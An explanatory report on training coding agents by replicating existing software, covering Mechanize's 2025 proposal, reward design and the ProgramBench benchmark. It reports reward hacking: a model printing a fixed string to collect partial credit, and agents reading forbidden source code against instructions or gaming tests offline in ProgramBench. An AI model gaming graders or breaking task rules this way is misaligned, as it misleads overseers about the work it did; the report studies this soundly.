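# Training AI agents by having them replicate existing software

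## How coding agents are trained, and what a program to copy adds

Replication training teaches AI agents to write software by giving them an existing program and having them write a new one that behaves the same way. The existing program can be run on any input, so its outputs serve as the answer key and no person has to grade the result. The company Mechanize proposed the method in June 2025, and in 2026 several research groups built benchmarks and training sets based on it. The method is appealing because a great deal of software already exists, and much of it took people months or years to write. The main doubt is whether an agent that has practised copying also gets better at kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on, especially those where nobody has decided the right answer beforehand.

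### Training an agent

A coding agent is a language model working in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop behind OpenAI's Codex. Software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The software carries out the tool request, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is often the code left on the machine rather than the final message. A trajectory is the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and tool outputs.

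The most direct way to improve such an agent is to have it imitate good trajectories. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the recorded actions, usually those of a stronger "teacher" model. *SWE-Next* (2026), a typical example, trained a student model on 3,700 selected trajectories from two teachers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, which worked on programming tasks for at most 40 steps per attempt.

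Teachers also fail, so developers need a rule for choosing what the student imitates. The common rule is rejection sampling, which *CodeScout* (2026) traces through several earlier coding agents. Developers sample trajectories from a stronger model and keep only those that solved the task. This favours easy tasks, because the student never sees a task that the teacher never solves. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), the researchers recovered some of these tasks by giving the teacher information that it would not normally have. Training the student on all the resulting trajectories, rather than on a random subset the size of the rejection-sampled pool, raised the share of benchmark tasks it solved on the first attempt by 8.0 percentage points. The researchers credit the hard tasks, but the full set was also larger, which may explain part of the gain.

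Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no teacher. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), a paper from the data company Surge AI, describes this as now a standard stage in training coding agents. But an attempt with several hundred actions may receive only a single 0 or 1, and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result of the final tests gives little guidance about the steps in between.

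### The missing answer key

Rejection sampling by success and reinforcement learning both require an automatic way to recognise a good result. Developers therefore package each training task as an environment, which includes the task, an isolated computer or sandbox, the tools, and an automatic grader, which is the hardest part to obtain.

Software testers faced this difficulty long before anyone trained agents. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, a program, the program's output, and an oracle, which decides whether that output is correct. The oracle is usually the difficult part, because for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the oracle problem. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) notes that when a project lacks a detailed specification, developers fall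 back on writing test cases by hand, which takes a lot of time. Each new training task requires the same kind of work. For the Surge AI experiment, experts wrote the tasks and the hidden checks themselves.

Some programming tasks provide more to check the code against than others. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts translating a program into another language, when the original is often available and still runs, with repairing a fault, when there may be only a bug report and an incomplete set of tests. A request for an entirely new feature provides even less, unless its author also writes the tests.

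One inexpensive option is to have another language model judge the output. Mughal and Bilal object that an oracle deserves no more trust than the source of its verdicts, and a model judging without an external reference can rely only on what it learned in training. Their ranking of sources is conceptual and not based on measured error rates. The objection still matters for training, because a weak judge rewards the model for finding outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

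### A running program as the oracle

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree and treats any disagreement as a possible fault, so the tester does not need to know the right answer in advance. The uutils project, in which volunteers are rewriting the GNU project's basic command-line tools in the Rust programming language, uses this method. Its testing library, *uufuzz 0.6.0*, generates random inputs, runs the Rust tool and the GNU original on each, and compares the normal output, the error output and the exit code, a number that signals success or failure.

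In ordinary differential testing, a disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong. In replication training, the existing program, here called the reference program, is correct by definition, including its quirks and bugs. This gives the grader a definitive standard that almost no other software work provides. However, grading against it can only show that two programs behave the same way on an input, not that either does what its users need.

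The Unix tool wc, which counts the words, lines and characters in a text, is a small example. The command "wc -l" prints only the line count. QNX's *wc*, the manual page for one version of the tool, describes this option only as "Show lines". In fact, wc counts newline characters, the invisible marks that normally end each line. The technical standard for Unix tools, reproduced in *wc(1p)*, uses the word "line" in its one-line summary of the tool and refers to newline characters in the detailed description. GNU's *wc* manual states that an unfinished last line does not count. A file that contains only the word "hello" and no final newline therefore gives 0, although a reader would see one line.

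Suppose an agent has to copy wc and has only the short description. The obvious program counts lines as a reader would and returns 1 for that file. To discover the mistake, the agent has to suspect that the final newline might matter and run the reference on such a file. If it tries only ordinary files, its copy will match the original every time. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, a benchmark built on this kind of task, call the reference a "comprehensive but opaque oracle". It contains all of the expected behaviour, but the agent learns only about the inputs it tries. They compare the process to a developer asking a product manager what should happen in a given case. Choosing informative inputs is therefore part of the skill being trained. How much it matters depends on the documentation, since an agent with GNU's manual could get this case right without running the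 reference.

The grader for this task might consist of ten behavioural tests, each of which compares the copy's visible output with the original's and ignores the code. Eight tests use texts that end in a newline, and two use a single line without one. If the agent could see the tests, it could write a lookup table that stores the ten inputs with their outputs and counts nothing. This program would pass every test but fail on nearly every other file. For this reason, Yang and colleagues never show the tests to the agent. The agent can still run the original on any input, but it cannot build this table because it does not know which inputs the grader will use.

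Hidden tests can still be too few. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of tests covers a program's full behaviour. If the suite had contained only the eight ordinary files, the obvious copy of wc would have had a perfect score. A reference program makes it easy to add tests, since someone only has to choose another input and record the output, but the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

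In the uutils project, people do the copying, and they measure their progress with GNU's own test suite. Brockmeier (2025), in *Rewriting essential Linux packages in Rust*, reports that the Rust tools passed 139 of these tests in 2021 and about 500 of 617 by February 2025. He warns that even a tool with a perfect score may not be fully compatible, because the suite has gaps. Later that year, Ubuntu 25.10, a version of a widely used Linux system, came with the Rust tools. Its update service used the date command to look up when it had last checked for updates, but the Rust version returned the current date every time, and some machines stopped checking automatically (OMG! Ubuntu, 2025). GNU's suite had no test for the date option involved, according to sk, in *Rust Coreutils Bug That Broke Automatic Ubuntu 25.10 Updates Is Now Fixed*. The score has since risen to 645 of 690 tests, according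 to Linuxiac's *Rust-Based uutils Coreutils 0.10 Reaches 93.5% GNU Compatibility*, but it still measures agreement only on the cases the suite includes.

### Exact match and partial credit

The ten test results still have to be combined into one score. Under exact match, the score is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Under partial credit, the score is the pass rate, the share of tests passed. The table shows both scores for three attempts at copying wc.

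| Program | Eight texts with a final newline | Two texts without | Pass rate | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts newline characters | 8 passed | 2 passed | 1.0 | 1 |
| Counts lines as a reader would | 8 passed | 0 passed | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always prints 0 | 0 passed | 2 passed | 0.2 | 0 |

Exact match is a better measure than pass rate of what an agent can do. The program in the middle row counts the wrong thing, but its score of 0.8 suggests only a minor error. Yang and colleagues use the pass rate only to compare models, arguing that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Their main measure is the share of tasks resolved, meaning that all tests passed. They also report the share almost resolved, meaning that at least 95% of tests passed, a threshold the program in the middle row also misses.

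Training calls for something else: the score has to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. In the widely used group-relative methods, the model makes a number of attempts, G, at the same task, and the training procedure compares each reward with the others in the group. Mehta and colleagues give the usual formula. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

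A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and it is zero for every attempt when all the rewards are equal. Under exact match that happens whenever all G attempts pass or all G fail. If each attempt passes independently with probability q, all of them pass with probability q^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^G, so the chance that the group yields no signal is

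q^G + (1 − q)^G.

With G = 8 and q = 0.5, this is under 1%. At q = 0.1 it is 43%, at q = 0.05 it is 66%, and at q = 0.01 it is 92%. The harder the task, the more computing time goes into attempts from which the model learns nothing. This matters for replication training because large programs are supposed to be a major resource for it, and a copy of a large program has hundreds or thousands of chances to fail a test.

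Partial credit can restore the training signal. Suppose that in eight attempts at wc, four count lines as a reader would and four always print 0. Exact match gives all eight a reward of 0, so the model doesn't change. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, the first four score 0.8 and the others 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and training moves the model towards counting lines. It doesn't yet learn to count newlines, because no attempt did that. Once all eight attempts make the same mistake, they all score 0.8 and the signal disappears again. The model then needs one attempt that happens to run the reference program on a file where counting lines and counting newlines give different results.

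Partial credit has problems too. A plain pass rate weights every test equally, although some are far harder than others. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that this misdirects training and that the reward should account for each test's difficulty. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, takes the fraction of tests passed before the first failure and squares it. With ten tests, the first one passed is worth 0.01 and the last 0.19, which gives the model a strong incentive to pass them all. If the first text without a final newline came fifth in the list, the obvious copy of wc would earn 0.16 instead of 0.8.

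Carelessly designed partial credit can be worse than none. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a small model a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The model learned to earn this reward, often by writing programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". A pass rate is harder to exploit this way, since a fixed output earns credit only on tests whose expected output it happens to match.

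A denser signal does not necessarily produce a better model, either. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), models rewarded by pass rate improved faster at first than models rewarded by exact match, but finished only slightly ahead when they had one attempt per problem, and behind when they had many. In the run that the researchers compared task by task, the two rewards led to success on almost the same training problems. Those were code-generation problems with unit tests, and exact match evidently produced enough successes for the model to learn from. If a program is so large that no attempt passes every test, exact match would give the model nothing to learn from, and the faster early improvement from pass rate might matter much more than it did in that experiment.

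## The 2025 proposal by Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed replication training in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, an essay on reinforcement learning (RL) dated 20 June 2025. All three came from the research group Epoch AI and founded Mechanize, which, according to The Decoder, aims to automate all the work that people do at computers, starting with software development. Mechanize builds training environments and sells them to leading AI laboratories, but doesn't train models itself. Its founders therefore had a commercial interest in their main prediction, that laboratories would soon need far more environments. They supported it with an analogy, a calculation and a judgement about which skills copying software would teach, but reported no experiments.

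### The comparison with GPT-3

Three weeks earlier, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) had described the problem behind the proposal. They wrote that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that do very well on the narrow tasks they practised but generalise poorly to others. They blamed a shortage of data rather than the training algorithms, and expected richer, more varied environments to produce more general skill. They also noted that automatic grading is easy when a thorough set of tests already exists, but much harder when a customer gives open-ended instructions without a full specification, or when the grader must judge whether other programmers could maintain the code.

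The June essay compares reinforcement learning today with language models before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before then, developers usually trained a model on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 could take on many tasks after seeing only a few examples in its prompt, and it often did better than the fine-tuned models. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the earlier stage, because developers take a large pre-trained model and train it on a small number of specialised environments. They expect developers to move to thousands of diverse environments and the resulting models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

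The comparison with GPT-3 depends on what "diverse" means. GPT-3's training text covered many subjects and many kinds of writing. The programs to copy could also cover many subjects, from encryption to games, but the task would always be to match an existing program. Even if variety made GPT-3 general, thousands of copying tasks may not contain the right kind of variety.

### Ten thousand years of practice

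Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice the change would require by measuring tasks in the time a person would need to do them. They start with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025. At five minutes each, the roughly 600,000 mathematics problems it trained on would take a person 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of working day and night, which the essay rounds to six. By contrast, they estimate that people would have needed tens of thousands of years to write the 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) on which GPT-3 trained.

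DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of computing. Mechanize considers a run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would bring reinforcement learning close to the amount of computing that leading laboratories then used for pre-training. Because that is a thousand times as much computing, Mechanize multiplies the task time by the same factor, gets about 6,000 years, and settles on 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

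The multiplication is valid only if several other quantities stay the same. The relation can be written as

C = T × E × G × c,

where C is the total computing, T is the human time that the tasks represent, E is the number of epochs (passes through the set of tasks), G is the group size (attempts at each task per pass), and c is the computing that one attempt uses per hour of human task time. The essay states that it holds E and G at DeepSeek-R1's values, and it admits that nobody knows which way they will move as tasks become more diverse. It doesn't mention c, which also has to stay fixed. A larger model spends more computing on every token, so c rises and the same budget covers less task time.

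These choices make a large difference. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), a later essay by the same three people, gives DeepSeek-R1's group size as 64. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its own models, gives 16. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the total at 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Assumption | Task time needed, in years of continuous work |
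|---|---|
| As in the essay, before rounding | 5,700 |
| Ten minutes per mathematics problem instead of five | 11,400 |
| 16 attempts per task instead of 64 | 22,800 |
| Twice as many passes through the tasks | 2,850 |
| Ten times as much computing per hour of task time | 570 |

The figure of 10,000 years is a rough guess, and the true number could be ten times lower if models become much larger or reason at much greater length.

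The units are also a problem. Barnett and colleagues compare their total with large software projects such as Windows Server 2008, the game GTA V and Red Hat Linux 7.1, and estimate that each took around 10,000 years of human effort. Such estimates normally count working years, whereas the figure for DeepSeek-R1 counts every hour of the day. At 2,000 working hours a year, 50,000 hours are 25 working years, and a thousand times that is 25,000. The training run would then need the equivalent of two or three such projects, or four to five if the starting point is the rounded figure of 10,000 continuous years. The comparison is still right to within an order of magnitude, and it makes the amount seem more plausible, since people have already written that much software many times over. The first large training sets of 2026 provide some evidence on whether anyone can turn enough of that software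 into usable tasks.

The total also does not determine how long each task should be. Ten thousand continuous years could consist of 88 million one-hour tasks or 120,000 one-month tasks. The training would differ greatly, because only the long tasks give an agent practice in keeping a large project on course.

### Existing software as the raw material

Barnett and colleagues propose using existing software to train AI agents, just as developers use books, articles and forum posts that people wrote for other reasons to pre-train models. Each task would pair a reference program with a detailed specification, and the agent's version would have to match the reference program exactly. They suggest starting with command-line tools for obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, and later moving to websites, professional software and games. A task could also cover a single feature of a product.

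Hashing tools suit the method in that comparing outputs easily exposes mistakes. They turn any input into a fixed-length string, and even a small mistake in the algorithm usually changes the whole string. This also makes partial credit almost useless, because a program with one wrong step can fail nearly every test, just like a program with no correct steps. Such tasks are therefore prone to the problem of groups in which every attempt scores zero.

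Unlike an agent copying the Unix tool wc from a one-line description, the agent in this proposal has a detailed specification and mainly has to follow instructions. Mechanize doesn't discuss whether the agent may run the reference program. Later researchers put more weight on discovery. *ProgramGym* (2026), a paper on a system for producing replication tasks, describes the recent work as reconstructing a program's visible behaviour from documentation and an executable.

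Barnett and colleagues expect replication to train five skills that models of the time often lacked:

- reading long and detailed instructions accurately;
- carrying them out precisely, without errors;
- noticing earlier mistakes and recovering from them;
- performing consistently over a period comparable to a month of human development work;
- persisting through difficulties instead of settling for a solution that merely looks "good enough".

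Mechanize's example is an encryption tool of 10,000 lines. If a model wrote each line correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and never went back, the chance that all 10,000 lines were right would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A model rewarded only for a perfect copy therefore has to find and repair its own errors. This makes Mechanize's expectation plausible for the tasks themselves, but it doesn't establish that a model which learns to check an encryption tool against a specification will be equally careful in a project without a specification.

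### What the authors concede

Mechanize acknowledges three limits. First, good tests are hard to write and take a lot of engineering work. Second, programmers rarely need to copy software exactly, although they do when companies move software to a new platform, replace old systems or write a "clean-room" version, which is produced without looking at the original code. Third, Mechanize doubts that replication training would lead to the full automation of work. It thinks that the method could produce systems that complete very complex software projects from precise specifications, but that these systems would lack the open-ended abilities of people and might be poor at high-level management and at planning outside software. It describes the method as a bridge to some later approach, much as pre-training had to come before replication training.

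The third concession is larger than it may appear. In May the same authors had named the parts of an engineer's work that nobody could grade well, including following vague instructions and writing code that others can maintain. Replication training gets a reliable grader by choosing tasks in which those parts don't arise. The specification is complete, and behavioural tests check only what the program does, so a tangled program that matches the reference earns the same reward as a clean one. If the skills from the list don't carry over by themselves, the problem the authors described in May remains.

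They expected automation as a whole to be correspondingly slow. The Decoder reported that Barnett thought agents capable of any computer-based job might be 10 to 20 years away, while Besiroglu and Erdil estimated 20 to 30 years.

### Early objections

Readers soon questioned whether the training would generalise. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), a discussion thread of 9 July with the same title as the essay, a commenter called curious_cat_163 described the shift to thousands of environments as a hypothesis for the authors to prove. Even with comprehensive test suites, the commenter wrote, it was "not at all a given" that the training would carry over to entirely new tasks. The objection is fair, because Barnett and colleagues argue that replication would provide a great deal of practice but rely largely on the GPT-3 comparison to claim that it would help with other work. Testing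 that claim would require an experiment that trains models on copying software and evaluates them on something else.

Another commenter questioned whether existing software could be turned into training tasks as easily as the essay implied. Text can be used for pre-training almost unchanged, but most programs don't come with a detailed specification, so someone has to write one from the code. Other readers replied that a language model could draft the specification, or that recorded inputs and outputs could replace it. The benchmarks and training sets of 2026 largely avoid the problem by giving agents the existing documentation and letting them run the program.

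Another complaint was that the essay did not explain why practice on small, well-defined tasks would lead to competence on projects that take thousands of person-years. This misreads the 10,000-year figure, which is the total for all tasks, not the length of any one. The essay's argument still has a gap, because that total could consist entirely of short tasks.

A more general objection to the comparison with pre-training is that a model learns less from each unit of computing in reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that pre-training gives a model something to learn from with every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can require thousands or even millions of tokens before the model gets any feedback. If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and ends in a pass or a fail, the result carries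 at most one bit of information. Using as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training would therefore not supply as much information. The objection applies to all reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, though partial credit can weaken it a little for replication tasks.

### The turn towards expensive tasks

Two months after the proposal, the founders of Mechanize published an argument in some tension with it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would prefer a smaller number of carefully made tasks, at a few thousand dollars each, to a large number of cheap ones.

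Mechanize begins with the cost of using a task in training. At the time, an attempt at a demanding task produced about 100,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, a group of 64 attempts costs $96. Using the task in five training runs costs $480, close to the $500 that Mechanize gives as the least a laboratory could sensibly pay for a task. Mechanize expected attempts to become five times as long within a year, which would raise the cost to $480 per run and $2,400 for all five. It argues that a laboratory spending $2,400 on computing would be foolish to save money by using a $100 task from which a model learns little.

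This is a good reason to pay for quality, but how much to pay depends on how much each additional dollar improves a task, which the essay doesn't estimate. The price of Grok 4 also includes the seller's margin. The essay counts the full price because a laboratory could have sold the same computing to customers, but a laboratory with spare capacity would have a lower cost.

The August essay doesn't mention replication training, but its conclusion bears on the idea. The June proposal was attractive because abundant software could supply tasks in bulk. In August the authors expected laboratories to move away from procedurally generated tasks, which are produced automatically in large numbers, and towards tasks that full-time experts design individually. The two positions are compatible only if each task is long. At $2,400 per task, 10,000 years of practice would cost about $210 billion if each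 task took an hour and about $290 million if each took a month. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that a month-long task costs no more than a short one.

Mechanize's production has followed the August essay more closely than the June one. *What working at Mechanize is like*, an undated page for job applicants, describes tasks that one engineer designs, grades and checks, usually in about a week. The company had around 35 staff, so at that rate it could make fewer than 2,000 tasks a year. Even if each task represented a month of human work, a year's output would total less than 170 years of practice.

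The tasks also differ in kind. Some require the agent to question a simulated colleague or to look for faults in a newly added feature, with no fixed list of what it should find. Engineers grade the work using both ordinary tests and a language model that follows a marking guide. Mechanize explains that tests are reliable but "force prompts to be overly prescriptive", while a model is flexible but inconsistent. Replication avoids this trade-off by accepting the prescriptive prompt. Mechanize evidently also wanted to train and measure skills for which such a prompt is unsuitable, including knowing to consult someone before making an important design decision.

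Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* concludes that better environments are unlikely to push progress above the existing trend. It considers the view that earlier training runs used poor environments and that good ones will soon raise performance sharply.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories turn existing software into training tasks on a large scale, but mostly by having agents redo past changes rather than replicate whole programs. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. In the usual procedure, developers restore a project's code to its state before a past change and ask the agent to make the change again. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes grading such tasks with some tests that should fail before the agent's work and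 pass afterwards, and others that should pass throughout. The agent receives most of the program and only edits it. According to *ProgramGym*, a shortage of replication environments leaves developers training agents as editing assistants that favour small, local fixes.

Laboratories also buy copies of existing software to train agents to use it. This is easy to confuse with replication training, in which the agent itself does the copying. According to Kourabi and Patel, environment companies hire programmers to imitate sites such as DoorDash, often for about $20,000 per site, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies.

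There appears to be no public account of replication tasks in the training of two of the most prominent open models of 2026, K3 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI and GLM-5.2 from the laboratory Z.ai. Kimi (2026), the announcement of K3, lists a score of 77.8 for K3 on ProgramBench, the replication benchmark, against 63.7 for GLM-5.2. It mentions that K3's training emphasized long and challenging tasks but doesn't describe them as replication. The scores don't show how either model was trained, since a model could do well on the benchmark after training on other kinds of programming.

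The closest disclosure is in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6*, from October 2026. One of its five methods for producing coding tasks, CodeMidas, starts from the source code of existing projects. Agents pick out a piece of functionality, describe its observable behaviour in a specification and build an environment in which another agent has to implement it. The method needs no bug report or record of a past change. This is close to the June proposal, which included copying single features, but Xiaomi does not report what share of training these tasks made up.

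Xiaomi also departs from exact copying. Its developers revise or delete tests that demand anything absent from the specification, so an agent doesn't have to reproduce accidental details of the original that strict replication would preserve. To find these tests, which it treats as faults in the grader, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times, and an auditing agent then compares the test results with its own assessment of the solutions. This supports Barnett and colleagues' concession that deciding what a test should require takes effort even when there is working code to start from.

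In a separate part of the training, which the report calls "high-fidelity visual replication", the model has to reproduce a given visual target. The visual tasks as a whole cover websites, games, slides and other designs. The grader mainly measures similarity to the target, for instance pixel by pixel, and a language model adds an overall judgement. The task is explicitly to replicate how something looks, but not necessarily how it behaves.

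During reinforcement learning, the larger MiMo-V2.6 model improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Because the run mixed coding, office, visual and security tasks, the gain can't be attributed to replication or any other single component.

Published reports probably omit some of what laboratories do. Kourabi and Patel note that most environment companies keep their products closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. Even the sellers may not know how customers use the environments. One founder told Epoch AI that it would be hard to tell whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or to generate model solutions for imitation. The scarcity of disclosed replication tasks is therefore only weak evidence that laboratories don't use them.

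## ProgramBench: open-source programs turned into graded tasks

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard published ProgramBench, a set of 200 replication tasks. Instead of the detailed specifications Mechanize had proposed, the agent gets the program's ordinary documentation and an executable it can run. Other AI agents did most of the work of building the tasks. ProgramBench is meant to measure models, but the researchers note that the same procedure can generate training data, and later projects trained models on similar tasks.

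### From repository to task

ProgramBench draws its tasks from public GitHub projects that produce a standalone executable, a compiled program that runs by itself. Most of these projects are written in languages such as C, Rust and Go. A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns each project into a task.

The agent first compiles the program. It reads the installation notes, installs missing components and records the commands that worked in a build script. This step usually takes the most resources. The resulting executable becomes the reference program.

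Next, the agent writes the tests. Of the 200 projects, 59 had no tests, and the rest had mostly unit tests, which call individual functions in the source code. Unit tests can't grade a copy, because the copy may have no functions with those names and may be in another language. To write behavioural tests instead, the agent reads the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, runs the program on many inputs, and turns what it observes into conditions that a copy must also meet. For example, one test for the compression tool zstd compresses random bytes and confirms that the tool's integrity check accepts the result. It then changes one byte of the compressed file and confirms that the check fails.

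The number of tests depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them. A single general request produced an average of 27.8 tests per program, and six narrower requests, about features such as command options and help text, produced 51.7. The researchers adopted a method in which the agent measures which lines of the source code its tests have run and keeps adding tests for the lines they missed. This produced a median of about 750 tests. About a fifth of the benchmark's tests come from the projects' own test suites.

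An automatic checker flags tests that check too little, such as those that only confirm the program exited normally, and the agent revises them. The pipeline then discards any test that the reference program doesn't pass every time or that a dummy program passes.

In the last step, the agent deletes the source code and anything else that reveals how the program works inside, but keeps the usage documentation. In early versions, it did this in the same environment where it had compiled the program, and leftover build files revealed parts of the code. The researchers now copy only the executable into a clean container and wipe the project's version history. They set the file permissions so that an agent being tested can run the program but not read it, which prevents the agent from decompiling it back into source code. They also supply images, recordings and other unusual files that the tests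 need, since the agent might not be able to make them.

An agent attempting a task has six hours, up to 1,000 steps and no internet access, and it can write its copy in any programming language.

The agent that builds the tasks can spend at most $3 on each of its three steps, or $9 per task. At that limit, 200 tasks would cost $1,800, less than Mechanize expected laboratories to pay for a single good task. A first version of a replication task can therefore be very cheap, although the $9 excludes the researchers' time and the projects they rejected.

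The researchers rejected a chess client that plays through an online server and an encyclopedia reader that downloads its pages, because neither works offline. They kept 18 networking tools, which an agent can test offline by having the computer connect to itself. All 200 programs run from the command line, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how easily the procedure would work for software with a graphical interface.

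### The size of the programs

The tasks range from tools of a few hundred lines to the audio and video processor FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The table gives the main figures from Yang and colleagues.

| | Median | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,635 | 212 | 2,701,283 |
| Code files | 50 | 1 | 5,342 |
| Tests | 770 | 224 | 14,645 |
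| Contributors | 22 | 1 | 422 |
| Age of the project in years | 7.9 | 0.3 | 17.8 |

ProgramBench has 248,853 tests in total. *SpecFirst* (2026), a paper on a method for agents that attempt the benchmark, reports that 107 of the reference programs are in Rust, 46 in Go and 45 in C or C++, with one each in Java and Haskell. It lists 28 tasks as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard.

Yang and colleagues guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, and possibly weeks or months. They base this on the size and history of the projects and didn't have anyone attempt the tasks.

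### What the tests check

The grader's accuracy depends on its tests, so ProgramBench measures their quality in two ways. The first is line coverage, the share of the program's source lines that run at least once during testing. Code that never runs during testing can't affect the score.

| Projects compared | Generated tests | Developers' own tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 projects, with any kind of test suite | 79.7% | 56.8% |
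| 12 projects with a dedicated behavioural suite | 62.2% | 66.1% |

The first row makes the generated tests look better than the developers' own, but many of the projects in it had never tested the whole program thoroughly. The second row is a fairer comparison, because both sets of tests run the finished program from the outside. Here the developers' tests cover slightly more. (The individual figures for the 12 projects give the generated tests an average of 64.5%, a little above the 62.2% that the paper states, but still below the developers' average.)

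The generated tests covered at least as much code as the developers' own tests on six of the 12 projects, but fell more than ten percentage points short on four. For FFmpeg they covered 46.7% of the code, against 59.0% for the project's own suite. For Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, they covered only 13.0%, against 24.8%, so a copy could lack much of what Doxygen does and still pass every test. The researchers chose these 12 from the benchmark's harder tasks, so automatic test writing seems to work less well on complicated programs. This is a problem for replication training, because complicated programs are supposed to supply the long tasks.

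High coverage doesn't guarantee a good test either. In the earlier wc example, tests on ordinary files could run every line of the original's counting code without revealing that a copy mishandles files with no final newline.

The second measure is how often an obviously wrong program passes the tests. Without the automatic checker, a dummy program passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests. With the checker, it passed 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted the tests it still passed, which affected 24 tasks. They also ran four leading models against both versions of the tests. The weaker tests had inflated every model's score by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the models ranked in the same order on both versions.

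Tests can easily reject a dummy program, so a more demanding check would try them on copies that are almost right. One of the paper's example tests, for the database DuckDB, loads a table with two people, asks for those with a value above 150, and checks that the command succeeds and that the output contains "Bob" and not "Alice". A copy that printed the right row in the wrong format would pass. The checker's rules advise against looking for such a short piece of text, so some weak conditions evidently remain. A copy may therefore pass every test without exactly matching the reference program's output.

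The tests also don't measure speed, memory use or disk space. A copy could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still receive full marks, as long as it finishes each test in time. Speed is a large part of what makes a database or a compression tool useful, but training on these tests alone would not reward a model for making programs any faster than the time limit requires.

### When the original code is within reach

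Because the reference programs are open source, anyone with internet access can find their code. Yang and colleagues tested four models with unrestricted internet access but instructed them not to look for the code. Nine language-model judges, three from each of three model families, read the record of every attempt. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

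By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. The much weaker GPT-5 mini cheated on 1%. Looking up source code accounted for 79–95% of the flagged attempts by the three stronger models.

These rates are approximate because the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for those three models. Much of the disagreement concerned borderline cases, such as whether an agent may read the code of a separate library that the reference program uses. Judges this unreliable would also be a poor basis for training rewards, since they would penalize some honest attempts and miss some dishonest ones. The main benchmark blocks internet access entirely.

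Snorkel AI (2026), an AI data and evaluation company, notes that the ProgramBench team later reported reward hacking even with the internet blocked. In reward hacking, an agent earns a score without doing the intended work.

A model may also remember the code from its training data. To test this, Yang and colleagues required models to write each copy in a different language from the original, so that they couldn't just reproduce remembered code. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and barely changed for the others. The two Claude models may have relied on memory, or the rule may have pushed them into languages they use less well. The GPT models' gains suggest that the choice of language itself affects scores, since the rule made models use Python more often. A model that remembers how a program works could also translate its design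 into another language, so unchanged scores wouldn't rule out memory.

### First results and the shape of the code

ProgramBench tested nine models with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. None of them fully resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 3.0% of tasks almost resolved, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1.6%. The other six, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none. Largely the same tasks were hard for all the models. They all did better on small tools, such as the file manager nnn, than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

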